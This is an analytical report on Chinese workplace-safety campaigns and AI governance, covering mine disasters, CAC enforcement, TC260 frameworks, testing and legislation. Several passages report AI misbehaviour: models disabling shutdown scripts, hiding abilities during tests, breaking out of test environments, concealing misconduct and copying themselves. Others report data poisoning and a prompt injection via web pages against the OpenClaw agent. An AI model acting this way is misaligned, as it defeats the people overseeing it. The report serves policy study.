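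Shi and Xi found that when deaths in the other cities of a province were 10 per cent higher, a city's own deaths were roughly 4 per cent higher. They found no reliable link with cities within 250 kilometres but in another province. The link within provinces grew stronger after the penalties of 2005 and as national party congresses approached. It was weaker where the city's party secretary was a native of the province, perhaps for the reason Jia and Nie suggest.

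A provincial crackdown could produce a similar pattern by reducing deaths in all of a province's cities at once. The link remained strong in one version of the analysis that allowed for different shocks in each province every quarter, but in another version the estimate became too imprecise to be useful. Mayors who only have to match their rivals can also relax when their rivals do, so competition lowers deaths only as long as superiors keep rewarding the safest cities.

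### What the Xiangshui explosion left behind

Chemical plants are a harder test of campaigns than coal mines because their worst accidents are rarer. On 21 March 2019, an explosion at the Tianjiayi chemical plant in Xiangshui county, Jiangsu, killed 78 people. State Council investigators found that the company had illegally stored chemical waste for years until it heated up and caught fire. The national safety regulator had listed 13 problems at the plant a year before the explosion. Less than four years before Xiangshui, explosions at a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin had left 173 people dead or missing and led to nationwide inspections.

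The crackdown after the Xiangshui explosion lasted much longer than a month of inspections. Within two weeks, the local authorities decided to close the entire chemical park, including firms that had not had an explosion. In late 2019, the central government sent a team to supervise a year-long safety drive across Jiangsu. A national three-year drive began in April 2020 and ran until the end of 2022.

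Some of the changes were permanent. In early 2020 the leadership told local governments that at least three-quarters of their hazardous-chemical inspectors should have relevant qualifications and experience by the end of 2022. A 2021 change to the criminal law made certain dangerous practices, such as switching off safety alarms, a crime even if nobody had been hurt. The Work Safety Law, revised the same year, raised the maximum fine for a company to 100 million yuan. These rules address a weakness in Jia and Nie's model, because they let the state punish a company for a danger before it causes an accident.

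Smaller accidents of the same kind continued. In January 2023 an explosion at a chemical plant in Panjin, Liaoning, killed 13 people, and another in Gaomi, Shandong, killed at least five in May 2025. Neither came close to the toll at Xiangshui. That is encouraging, but several years also passed between the explosions at Tianjin and Xiangshui, so a gap of that length can be luck. The smaller accidents suggest that the safety work has at best reduced the danger.

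### The three-year action of 2024–2026

In January 2024 the government began another three-year action on workplace safety, which it said would tackle the root causes of accidents. China has therefore spent most of the years since Xiangshui under national safety drives. Each has a deadline, like a campaign, but together they look more like a permanent programme that the government renews every few years.

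In 2025, the second year, workplace accidents fell by 8.7 per cent to just over 19,800, and deaths from them fell by 7 per cent to 18,261. The death rate in coal mining fell by 23.7 per cent. Nine major accidents killed 129 people (Jiang, 2026, *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025*). The State Council's work-safety office sent 22 teams around the country to inspect and evaluate local safety work, according to China Daily.

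Deaths across all mining fell by only 6.1 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China reports fewer coal mining accidents, fatalities in 2025* (2025), so other mines must have done much worse than coal mines. It is also hard to credit the action with the whole decline in coal mining deaths, because coal mining had been getting safer for two decades before the action began.

In January 2026, Shanxi's coal-safety bureau announced that accidents had fallen for four years in a row and that deaths in 2025 were 71.4 per cent lower than in 2021, according to GMT8 Press' *During the "14th Five-Year Plan" period, Shanxi's coal production increased* (2026). On 22 May, a gas explosion at the province's Liushenyu mine killed at least 82 people, more than a third as many as died in all of China's coal-mine accidents in 2025. It was the country's deadliest coal-mine accident since 2009.

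Liushenyu was a large mine that officials already knew about. It could produce 1.2 million tonnes a year, more than the average mine in 2019, and the national regulator had put it on a list of disaster-prone mines in 2024 because of its high gas content, Fortune (2026) reported. Its owner received two penalties for safety violations in 2025. Qinyuan county's party secretary, Zhao Yongjin, inspected the mine a few months before the explosion, according to *In China's coal country, party chief called to account after fatal safety failures* (Zhang, 2026).

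The regulators knew the mine was dangerous, but the company apparently hid what it was doing. Rescuers found that the blueprints did not match the real tunnels. In the BBC's *Secret tunnels and unregistered workers*, a miner says the company did not let workers wear tracking devices, because these would have revealed that it was mining coal seams without approval. The Chinese magazine Caixin suggested that the company had also exceeded its legal production limit, according to Dialogue Earth.

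A familiar crackdown followed. Shanxi inspected mines across the province, and 109 had suspended work by 25 May. National coal output in June was 9.7 per cent lower than a year earlier (Reuters, *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident*, 2026). On 6 July, central agencies including the Supreme People's Court launched a campaign against illegal mining and falsified safety work (Global Times, *China launches multi-agency campaign to crack down on illegal mining*, 2026). The three-year action was still running, which suggests the agencies did not think the action was enough.

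The party investigated Zhao as well as the officials responsible for supervision. Liang (2026) reported in *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast* that these officials included a deputy director of Shanxi's emergency management department. In July, the top mine-safety official in a major coal region came under investigation for corruption, according to *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (Associated Press, 2026). If investigators prove corruption, then a dedicated regulator made collusion harder in Shanxi's mines but did not end it.

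### Disasters too rare to count

Death ceilings and competition between cities could work in coal mining because miners died every week. A mayor could see deaths fall within a year, and superiors could compare the city's count with those of neighboring cities. Even with some cheating, the yearly count gave officials a reason to keep improving safety long after the public had forgotten the last explosion.

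That incentive weakens as accidents become rarer. Suppose a chemical park has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year. An official who serves for five years and does nothing about the risk has a 95 per cent chance of leaving office without one. Halving the risk raises that chance to 97.5 per cent. Superiors will almost always see the same result from both officials, but the one who reduced the risk will have spent more money and slowed growth.

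Superiors can't judge officials by yearly deaths from a catastrophe that has never happened, such as losing control of an advanced AI system. They can still judge officials by safety measures that should make a disaster less likely, such as the number of qualified inspectors or the share of gas alarms that work. But a company can fake these more easily than it can hide 82 deaths. On paper, Liushenyu had blueprints, inspections and a place on the regulator's list of dangerous mines.

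## Has China governed AI by campaign or by routine so far?

China has governed AI in both ways, often through the same agency. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, requires companies to register chatbots and label AI-generated content all year round. In April 2025 and April 2026, it also began special actions against AI products and posts that broke the rules. Nearly all of this enforcement concerns harmful content, deception and missing registrations. Frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models through misuse or loss of human control, appears mainly in voluntary documents.

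### One word for safety and security

Chinese policy uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, uses both words in the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents, including a system acting against its makers' wishes. Security means protection against attackers and, for a government, against political threats.

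TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows how much the word *anquan* covers. TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, lists *anquan* risks that include false chatbot output, biased algorithms, leaked personal data, robots that injure people, models that resist shutdown, and foreign governments cutting off China's chip supply. An official told to improve AI *anquan* could spend a year on any of these, so more attention to *anquan* does not necessarily mean more attention to frontier risk.

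The official goal of keeping AI "controllable" is just as broad. Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that the term can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

### The special actions of 2025 and 2026

The CAC runs a series of internet clean-up campaigns called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"). In April 2025 it launched a three-month *Qinglang* campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted tools such as unregistered AI products and programs for faking faces and voices. The second targeted content made with such tools, including rumours, pornography and impersonations.

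A larger special action began in April 2026 and followed the same order. 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a notice on the CAC's website, lists the first phase's targets as unregistered models, weak safety review on AI platforms, data poisoning and missing labels. The CAC then turned to false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and fake accounts run by AI. It reported the second phase's results in September, according to 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

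| Official results | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products, websites and apps dealt with | Over 3,500 | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | Over 960,000 | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalized | Over 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

The September content total is lower than July's, so it must cover only the second phase. The two phases of 2026 therefore removed more than 11.6 million items in total. In the first phase, the CAC also took down nine open-source datasets and over 1,300 AI goods from online shops.

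The CAC dealt with four times as many products in the first phase of 2026 as in the first phase of 2025. That doesn't show that misuse quadrupled, because far more people were using AI by then and the regulator decides how hard to look. The figures count what officials did, so they don't show how many of the removed apps and videos soon reappeared under new names. Air monitors, by contrast, could record how fast sulphur dioxide came back after an inspection.

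These were mild campaigns by the criteria used for earlier ones. They had a single theme, phases and a special channel for public complaints, and each provincial office had results to report. Jiangsu, for example, collected tips on five kinds of violation, and Guangdong summoned companies for warnings. But policing online content is the CAC's ordinary work, so it did not need to borrow officials from other jobs or suspend the usual rules, as the poverty drive did.

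### Which targets bear on frontier risk?

| Target in 2026 | What the CAC was looking for | Relevance to frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Invented disasters, violent videos, disturbing cartoons for children | Very little |
| Fraud and impersonation | Swapped faces and cloned voices, fake accounts run by AI | Misuse, but rarely on a catastrophic scale |
| Unregistered models | Services that had skipped registration | Indirect: registration shows the state which services exist |
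| Data poisoning | Corrupted training data or sources that a model consults | Partial: the same method can plant hidden behaviour in a model |
| Weak safety review | Platforms that fail to catch prohibited requests and answers | The most direct, since a filter can also block dangerous requests |

The last three belonged to the first phase, which dealt with the systems themselves. Some companies' responses had uses beyond censorship. MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, said it was detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, built a checking system for users who disguise their intentions over several messages. A filter built to stop banned political answers can be adapted to stop instructions for an attack, but it is much less useful against a model that breaks the rules while carrying out an innocent request.

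The second phase barely addressed frontier risk. The CAC published seven groups of typical cases as a warning to others. They included accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with lurid new plots, and chatbots that produced pornographic dialogue. None involved a model that could mount a serious cyberattack or help someone make a weapon.

### Rules and their legal force

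China regulates particular uses of AI through separate rules rather than a single AI law. It also has a large body of voluntary guidance for companies.

| Instrument | Date | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force August 2023 | Binding | Duties on data and content; security assessment and registration for many public services |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Binding | Visible or embedded marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video |
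| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Binding law, but no new duties | General support for AI development and safety |
| Ethics review measures | Issued April 2026 | Binding | Ethics committees must review AI projects before they proceed |
| Rules on AI companions | In force July 2026 | Binding | Protection for users of services that offer emotional relationships |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Voluntary | List of risks, safeguards and advice |
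| Company safety commitments | 2024–2026 | Voluntary | Promises on testing and risk management |
| Comprehensive AI law | Not yet adopted | Promised | Undecided |

The 2023 measures matter most because they let the state check a service before the public uses it. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. The measures don't cover research or products that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a very capable model without triggering them.

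The checks mostly concern what a chatbot says, so a model that is good at breaking into computer networks could still pass. A national standard used in the process lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Companies prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is supposed to refuse. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants to register has good reason to meet it.

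The newer rules also deal mainly with visible, everyday harms. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), by the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, describes how the CAC and four other agencies revised their rules on AI companions before issuing them in April 2026. The final version banned virtual partners for minors and required a parent's consent for users under 14. But it dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. Providers must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

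The ethics rules from the same month could reach further into research. They require universities, institutes and companies to have a committee review AI projects in advance, and some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The government considered requiring committees only "where conditions permit" but dropped that exception. How strict the reviews will be depends partly on standards that state institutes are still writing.

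The revised Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of these texts but probably the least practical effect on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that the law's new clause added no legal requirements.

### A framework revised every September

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It released version 3.0 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week on 14 September 2026, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC guided the drafting, and research institutes, companies and the CAC's technical centre took part.

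The framework isn't law, but regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies' conduct, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that contributors to the second version included the country's most influential government-linked technical bodies, along with Alibaba and Huawei, and suggested that it could be a foundation for later policy.

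The AI Safety Governance Framework's treatment of frontier risk has grown with each revision. The first version dealt mostly with flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use. The second added a principle about preventing loss of control and, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a way to grade risks by severity. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory told China Daily that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

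Version 3.0 is much more specific. TC260 describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that the pace may exceed what people can predict or control. A separate appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions.

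Yet the same document makes promoting innovation the "first priority". It recommends tolerance for new products and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under supervision with some protection if they make mistakes. TC260 calls for research into shared principles on catastrophic risk, but it does not give a level of danger at which a developer has to stop.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued in 2025 that the CAC had slowed its work on binding rules and was keeping its influence through yearly updates to the framework. The 2026 rules on AI companions show that the CAC was still willing to regulate where it saw immediate harm to children. But the description still fits its approach to the risk of losing control of AI.

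### Standards and tests

In March 2026 TC260 gave AI safety its own working group, after years of handling it alongside subjects such as quantum computing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. The vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity response centre, a police research institute and other state bodies. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks.

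The group's priorities for the year were more immediate and included the safety of agents and AI companions, ways to rate companies' safety capabilities, and data protection. A 90-page TC260 report on agents then identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The report focused on leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread between agents, but also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

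Testing has developed less evenly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, first published a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, in 2024. In 2025 CAICT published results only on models inventing facts and on the security of coding models. The benchmark's second version, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these.

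Companies choose whether to take part in CAICT's AI safety evaluations. They register their models, CAICT tests them, and those assessed can receive certificates, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) explains. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models. A developer with a dangerous model can therefore skip the tests, or take them without the public learning how its model did.

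In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a second state benchmark, because it considered existing frameworks inadequate (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will test content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the registration standard. If the lists are the same, the new benchmark will mostly measure familiar problems more thoroughly.

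Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regular professional testing was urgently needed for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The plan is to combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This is good evidence that such testing was not yet routine in September 2026, because an official promoting a new framework had little reason to exaggerate the shortage.

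### Company promises and a national association

Leading Chinese developers signed safety commitments organized through CAICT at the end of 2024 and renewed them at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. The second version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, did not join the second round. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that made separate promises at the 2024 international summit in Seoul had fulfilled them. Companies elsewhere had also kept those promises unevenly.

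In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another set of commitments, this time on agents. There is no public sign that a regulator would punish a company for breaking any of these promises.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which renewed the 2024 commitments, is China's closest equivalent to a national AI safety institute. Leading research institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to years of effort by experts with access to senior officials and foreign scientists. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The association is a network of existing institutions and has no regulatory powers.

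Some of the most relevant technical work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, which in July 2025 published a plan for managing frontier risks and tests of how dangerous existing models were. Chinese researchers elsewhere have studied agents that conceal misconduct and models that copy themselves. This work gives the state expertise it could use in regulation, but none of it obliges companies to act on the findings.

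### The law that keeps being promised

The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, and groups of scholars began publishing drafts. Later plans used broader wording. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the drafting groups, argued that the government was updating many laws together and had not given up on an AI law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. By spring 2026, three academic groups had proposed model laws, and two of them had begun to discuss extreme risks from advanced AI explicitly. In April, however, articles in state media argued that a single law would be premature or too rigid.

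On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department director at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and establish safety standards for the whole life of a system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that the justice minister had promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation.

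According to National Business Daily's report on the same press conference (2026), the government also plans to encourage developers to disclose risks and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities. It would review the rules periodically, give companies time to adapt and set up sandboxes for different industries. Incident reports would be particularly useful because regulators could learn from near misses without waiting for a disaster. But the government has not said whether reporting would be compulsory, who would receive the reports or when a draft law would appear.

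In November, China's market regulator said the country was also working with several others on an international standard for managing risks from generative AI, including deepfakes and poisoned models, Xinhua reported. Such standards are normally voluntary.

### How the campaigns and the rules connect

The 2026 special action partly enforced existing rules. Two of the first phase's targets, registration and labelling, were already legal duties. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 products, which suggests that many companies had ignored such duties until the CAC made them a priority. Many companies had likewise ignored China's environmental rules before central inspections.

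But the CAC has an advantage over a city's environmental bureau because it can reach many small developers through a few large companies, such as the phone makers whose app stores distribute the developers' apps. During the first phase, Huawei's store added a special check that generative AI apps had registered and met the labelling rules. In the second phase, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo also tightened entry to their stores and retested apps already on sale. If the stores keep these checks, some enforcement will continue without another campaign.

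According to the notice on the second phase, platforms are improving their "normalized", or routine, governance of AI content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports only that the CAC will keep monitoring new risks and take further steps. The 2025 action had also tackled registration and labelling, so one campaign was clearly not enough to resolve those issues.

A burst of attention can also speed up permanent work, as it did with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a computer for its owner. OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. The national cybersecurity response centre followed in mid-March, warning particularly about instructions hidden in web pages, which could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming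 Manual", named after the program's Chinese nickname. Posts about the manual passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely, and an industry alliance began testing the cloud services that hosted it. The 90-page report on agents followed. Chinese committees were already working on agent standards before OpenClaw appeared, but Concordia AI expected the scare to speed up that work considerably. That seems right, because ministries had publicly identified a problem and needed something lasting to recommend.

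### Money, people and testing capacity

The clearest sign of lasting investment would be a budget. China publishes large funding figures for AI development. In October 2026 Caixin carried reports on a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund and on 800 billion yuan of state-backed financing for the digital economy, AI and other fields. There appears to be no public total for state spending on AI safety. State institutes pay people to write standards and test models, so some money is clearly being spent, but outsiders cannot tell whether the amount is rising.

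There is also no public count of people who test advanced AI, although there is one for disease-control workers. TC260's working group is weak evidence of capacity, because its leaders already run or work for other institutions. Like the Patriotic Health committees, it coordinates people whom other institutions pay.

Private and non-profit organizations fill some of the gap. Concordia AI runs a platform that independently measures frontier risks in models, and it summarizes some results in headlines on its newsletter page, *AI Safety in China*. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. The same page mentions a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Companies can increase or cut such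 spending quickly.

### Who could stop a release?

The CAC can keep a public chatbot off the Chinese market by withholding registration. It can also warn or fine a service that is already running, remove its app from stores or shut it down. Local offices have used some of these powers against small products that broke the rules. There is no public case of the CAC blocking a leading model because tests found that it could cause a catastrophe.

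Open-weight models are harder to control because the developer publishes their parameters, and anyone can then run or change them. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safety features and that a developer cannot repair every copy. Chinese companies have released many of their best models this way.

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at hacking as its American rivals, and limited its most dangerous functions to vetted security partners. The model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai admitted that it would lose control over modifications once the weights were out, according to Axios' *A Chinese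 lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The company presented the delay as its own decision. No published Chinese rule appears to require a delay based on a model's hacking ability, or to explicitly let an agency halt training. New export controls on AI followed in October, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases. Arcesati had noted earlier that discussion of such controls might reflect worries about foreigners acquiring Chinese technology as much as concern about safety.

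### Attention from the top

China's central leadership is clearly paying more attention to AI. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first session devoted to AI since 2018 (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*). Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed it, warned at a conference that July that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). But late that year a major state-affiliated think tank still ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

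At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi made what Arcesati calls his first known reference to "loss of control" specifically about AI. He called for laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response systems. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told DigiChina that leaders had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind. Lu saw the change as meaningful but said China still placed only "modest requirements" on those models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers describe.

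Talks with the United States are another reason to work on these questions. The two governments held one official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed for two years. When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state groups. Chinese experts suggested exchanging testing methods, practising for AI emergencies and reporting incidents.

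In September the two leaders confirmed the dialogue, scheduled the next round for November and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Regular meetings would give Chinese ministries a recurring deadline and a foreign counterpart to answer. But the talks could lapse again if relations worsened. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, warned that China would not accept safety rules set by the United States alone.

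### AI Plus, the bigger mobilization

The government has made a much larger effort to spread the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, according to SESEC. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

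AI Plus has numerical targets, deadlines and model projects for others to copy. But it works through the ordinary ministries and covers so many goals that it resembles the New Socialist Countryside programme more than the poverty drive. In the next stage, according to Caijing's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026), the planning agency wants AI to take on dangerous and exhausting work first, such as mining and emergency rescue. It is also building national test centres for manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine. A second group of 34 model factories, announced in November, had already developed more than 1,000 industrial AI agents.

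Local officials responded enthusiastically, as they usually do to such plans. In July 2025, at a national conference on cities, Xi complained that proposals for new projects always named the same few industries: AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He asked whether every province really had to develop them. He was warning against duplication and waste, not about the safety of the technology. In July 2026, Caijing was still reporting new rounds of local support for AI companies, and in September it reported that many local five-year plans emphasized AI Plus.

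This mobilization could improve safety in some places, for example by taking people out of coal mines. It also puts agents into factories and power systems while the standards for them are still being prepared. At the press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng presented both the next stage of AI Plus and the plans for safety legislation. AI Plus already had adoption targets for 2027 and 2030, but Wang gave no date for the law.

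## Would AI safety get lasting investment or short campaigns?

Investment in AI safety would count as lasting if it survived a fall in political attention. Outsiders could check four things:

- multi-year funding, as a named item in a regular budget
- specialist staff on permanent contracts, whose main job is testing advanced models
- continuous testing of each leading model, before release and after major changes
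- legal authority to demand access to a model and to delay or withdraw it

One possible threshold for lasting investment is that staff and inflation-adjusted funding are still at least four-fifths of their peak five years after leaders have turned to something else. The exact figure is arbitrary, and passing it would not be enough. China's disease-control centres lost only about 5 per cent of their staff between 2009 and 2019, yet they ended the decade badly understaffed. In AI the workload is growing too, so a testing team of constant size would cover a smaller share of it every year.

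China has not faced this test on AI, because its leaders' attention has been rising since 2025. Outsiders also have little to track. The government publishes no totals for AI safety funding or staff, and in 2025 the national AI safety association had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers.

Published test results are scarce as well. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, of 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese developers. The researchers found published safety results for the specific model in only 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. Many of the 857 were probably minor variants, and companies may have tested more models privately, but outsiders would have no way to notice if private testing stopped.

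### The case for bursts

Local officials have little reason to spend money on frontier safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects separate accounts of what its contributors learned at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In his account, Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, wrote that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. Policing what chatbots say about politics helps with stability, but testing whether a model will resist being shut down helps with none of the four until something goes wrong.

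Graylin also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules rather than a research priority of their own. If so, their safety efforts will probably rise and fall with enforcement.

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that China's AI policy moves in cycles, depending on how the leadership sees the country's technological and economic position. They describe four eras. From 2017 to early 2020, China combined light regulation with heavy investment. The government then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, when it began loosening restrictions to revive growth. The fourth era began in early 2025, when DeepSeek's success sped up the adoption of AI and raised new doubts about how to pay for it.

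According to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang sees a similar pattern, in which regulation is lax, then suddenly strict, then lax again. The crackdown that began in 2020 cost technology firms more than $1 trillion in market value. Zhang says in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that the crackdown had few if any benefits, strengthened the dominant companies and badly damaged investors' confidence.

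Leaders who remember that cost may tolerate AI risks for longer, then act abruptly when they can no longer ignore them. Zhang gives a similar warning that the harm could be irreversible by the time top policymakers see its full extent, according to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*.

Expertise would also go out of date quickly between campaigns. Paul Triolo, another Asia Society fellow, points out that evaluators must understand how each model was trained and how their own benchmarks can become contaminated, for example when test questions leak into training data. An institute that stopped testing for two years would have to relearn much of this, whereas a mine inspector's knowledge of gas would still be useful after the same break.

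Neither Zhang nor Singer and Sheehan predict short campaigns for frontier safety specifically. That prediction is an inference from the cycles they describe. Those cycles have not eliminated earlier rules. The generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, during the looser period, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has kept registering chatbots since then.

### The case for lasting investment

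Registration and standards already give safety work a permanent base. Leaders also connect AI with national security, so powerful ministries have their own reasons to fund safety work. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He called for China to strengthen AI security comprehensively, The Straits Times reported.

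Triolo is the most optimistic of these analysts about China's institutions. He describes Xi's remarks on AI safety at the July conference as groundbreaking, and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". He thinks China has largely settled the debate over whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions and is now working out how to divide the job among them.

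The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest technical capacity. It trains large models itself, so its staff know firsthand how such systems work, and its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks on Chinese and foreign models. Tsinghua University and a Beijing institute led by the scientist Zeng Yi focus more on defining the risks and developing international standards. Because the work is spread across several institutions, it might survive the loss of any one patron, but no institution is clearly responsible for it.

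Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, thinks Beijing has pursued regulation and development together since 2023. She expects it to keep exploring risk tiers, pre-release testing and post-release monitoring for open-weight models. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), the safety standards promised in November would cover development as well as deployment. They could therefore apply to models that haven't been released.

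The anti-corruption drive is the best precedent for this forecast. Although nobody can measure corruption well, the drive has lasted fourteen years because it has a permanent agency and a leader with a personal stake in it. Xi has said publicly that AI should always remain under human control. If he came to treat that as a test of his leadership, frontier safety could gain similar protection.

But the people who know most about frontier models have little power over them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect approval. The laboratory also develops models, so it would be judging its competitors. The CAC has the opposite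 problem, since it can keep a chatbot off the market but was built to control online information.

National security money could also go to defending against foreign models rather than testing Chinese ones. Chen was writing about American models attacking Chinese systems. Better defences for the power grid would be valuable, but they would not reveal whether a Chinese model hides its abilities during a test.

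Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest are more cautious than Triolo. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), they call the safety association's creation a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China. But in AI Frontiers they conclude that frontier safety comes second to AI development and economic growth, and they see companies' compliance with their own promises as a key sign of seriousness. The SemiAnalysis figures are discouraging by that measure, although they count published results and many of the models predate the promises.

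### The case for a mixture

In this forecast, China keeps permanent controls on content and cybersecurity, launches campaigns after incidents, and covers frontier risk only thinly. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang Linghan, who led one of the groups drafting a model AI law, comes close to describing the first two parts. Zhang writes that China's approach stands out for rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems when a technology begins to cause tangible social concern. Zhang presents this as a strength because regulators can keep up with the technology without waiting for one overarching law.

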